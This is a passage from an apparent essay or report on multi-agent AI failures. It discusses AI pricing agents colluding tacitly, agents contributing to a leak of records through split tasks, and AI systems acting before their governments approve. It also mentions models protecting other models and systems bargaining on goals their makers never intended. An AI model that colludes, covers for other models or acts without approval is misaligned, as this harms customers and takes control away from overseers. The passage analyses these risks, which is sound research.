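However, improving individual agents did not always narrow the gap between how ethically they behaved alone and in teams. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.1 in both settings, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

The objection is weakest for tacit collusion. An agent aligned with its owner has no reason to lower a price that earns the owner more. If developers also trained it to care about customers, it could reject a proposed cartel, but in tacit collusion nobody proposes one. The agent only has to notice that a price cut would start a price war, and so keep its price where it is, as a human shopkeeper might. To protect customers, it would have to work out the competitive price and charge it even when its rival did not. In the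 example of two sellers, that would leave its owner with almost no profit, and the owner could switch to a less scrupulous agent.

Split tasks are a different problem, because an agent with good intentions can still lack the information it needs. In the example of the leaked records, the agent that reads them may not know that another agent can send them out. It could ask what its work is for, but a hacker could lie about the purpose. It could also refuse any work that might contribute to harm, but then it would refuse much useful work. Anthropic's hiring groups had no bad motive either, and most still chose the wrong option. Monitoring the whole task across all the agents would help more than further improving each agent's motives.

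Agents may be loyal to principals who want different things. Even a single agent may have to weigh the wishes of its developer, the company that deploys it and its user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. When there are several agents, each can serve its own principal faithfully and still contribute to a result that is bad for all the principals.

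In an example from an earlier version of the off-switch paper by Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments' approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it expects the other to act, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Making each system more loyal to its own government does not determine which outcome occurs. A system that always waited would be safer for the world, but a government that feared its rival might not want one.

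The objection therefore applies best to the OpenAI agents and to models that protect other models, since each agent could have behaved properly whatever the others did. It also applies to open price-fixing, if owners want their agents to obey the law, and to the bargain in AI 2027, which happens only because both systems have goals their makers never intended. It applies to the final steps of the production web, where the firms destroy what people need to live, but not to the earlier ones, where owners themselves give up supervision to keep pace with their rivals. It hardly applies when customers face high prices that no seller agreed on, or when governments have AI systems that each expect the other to act first.
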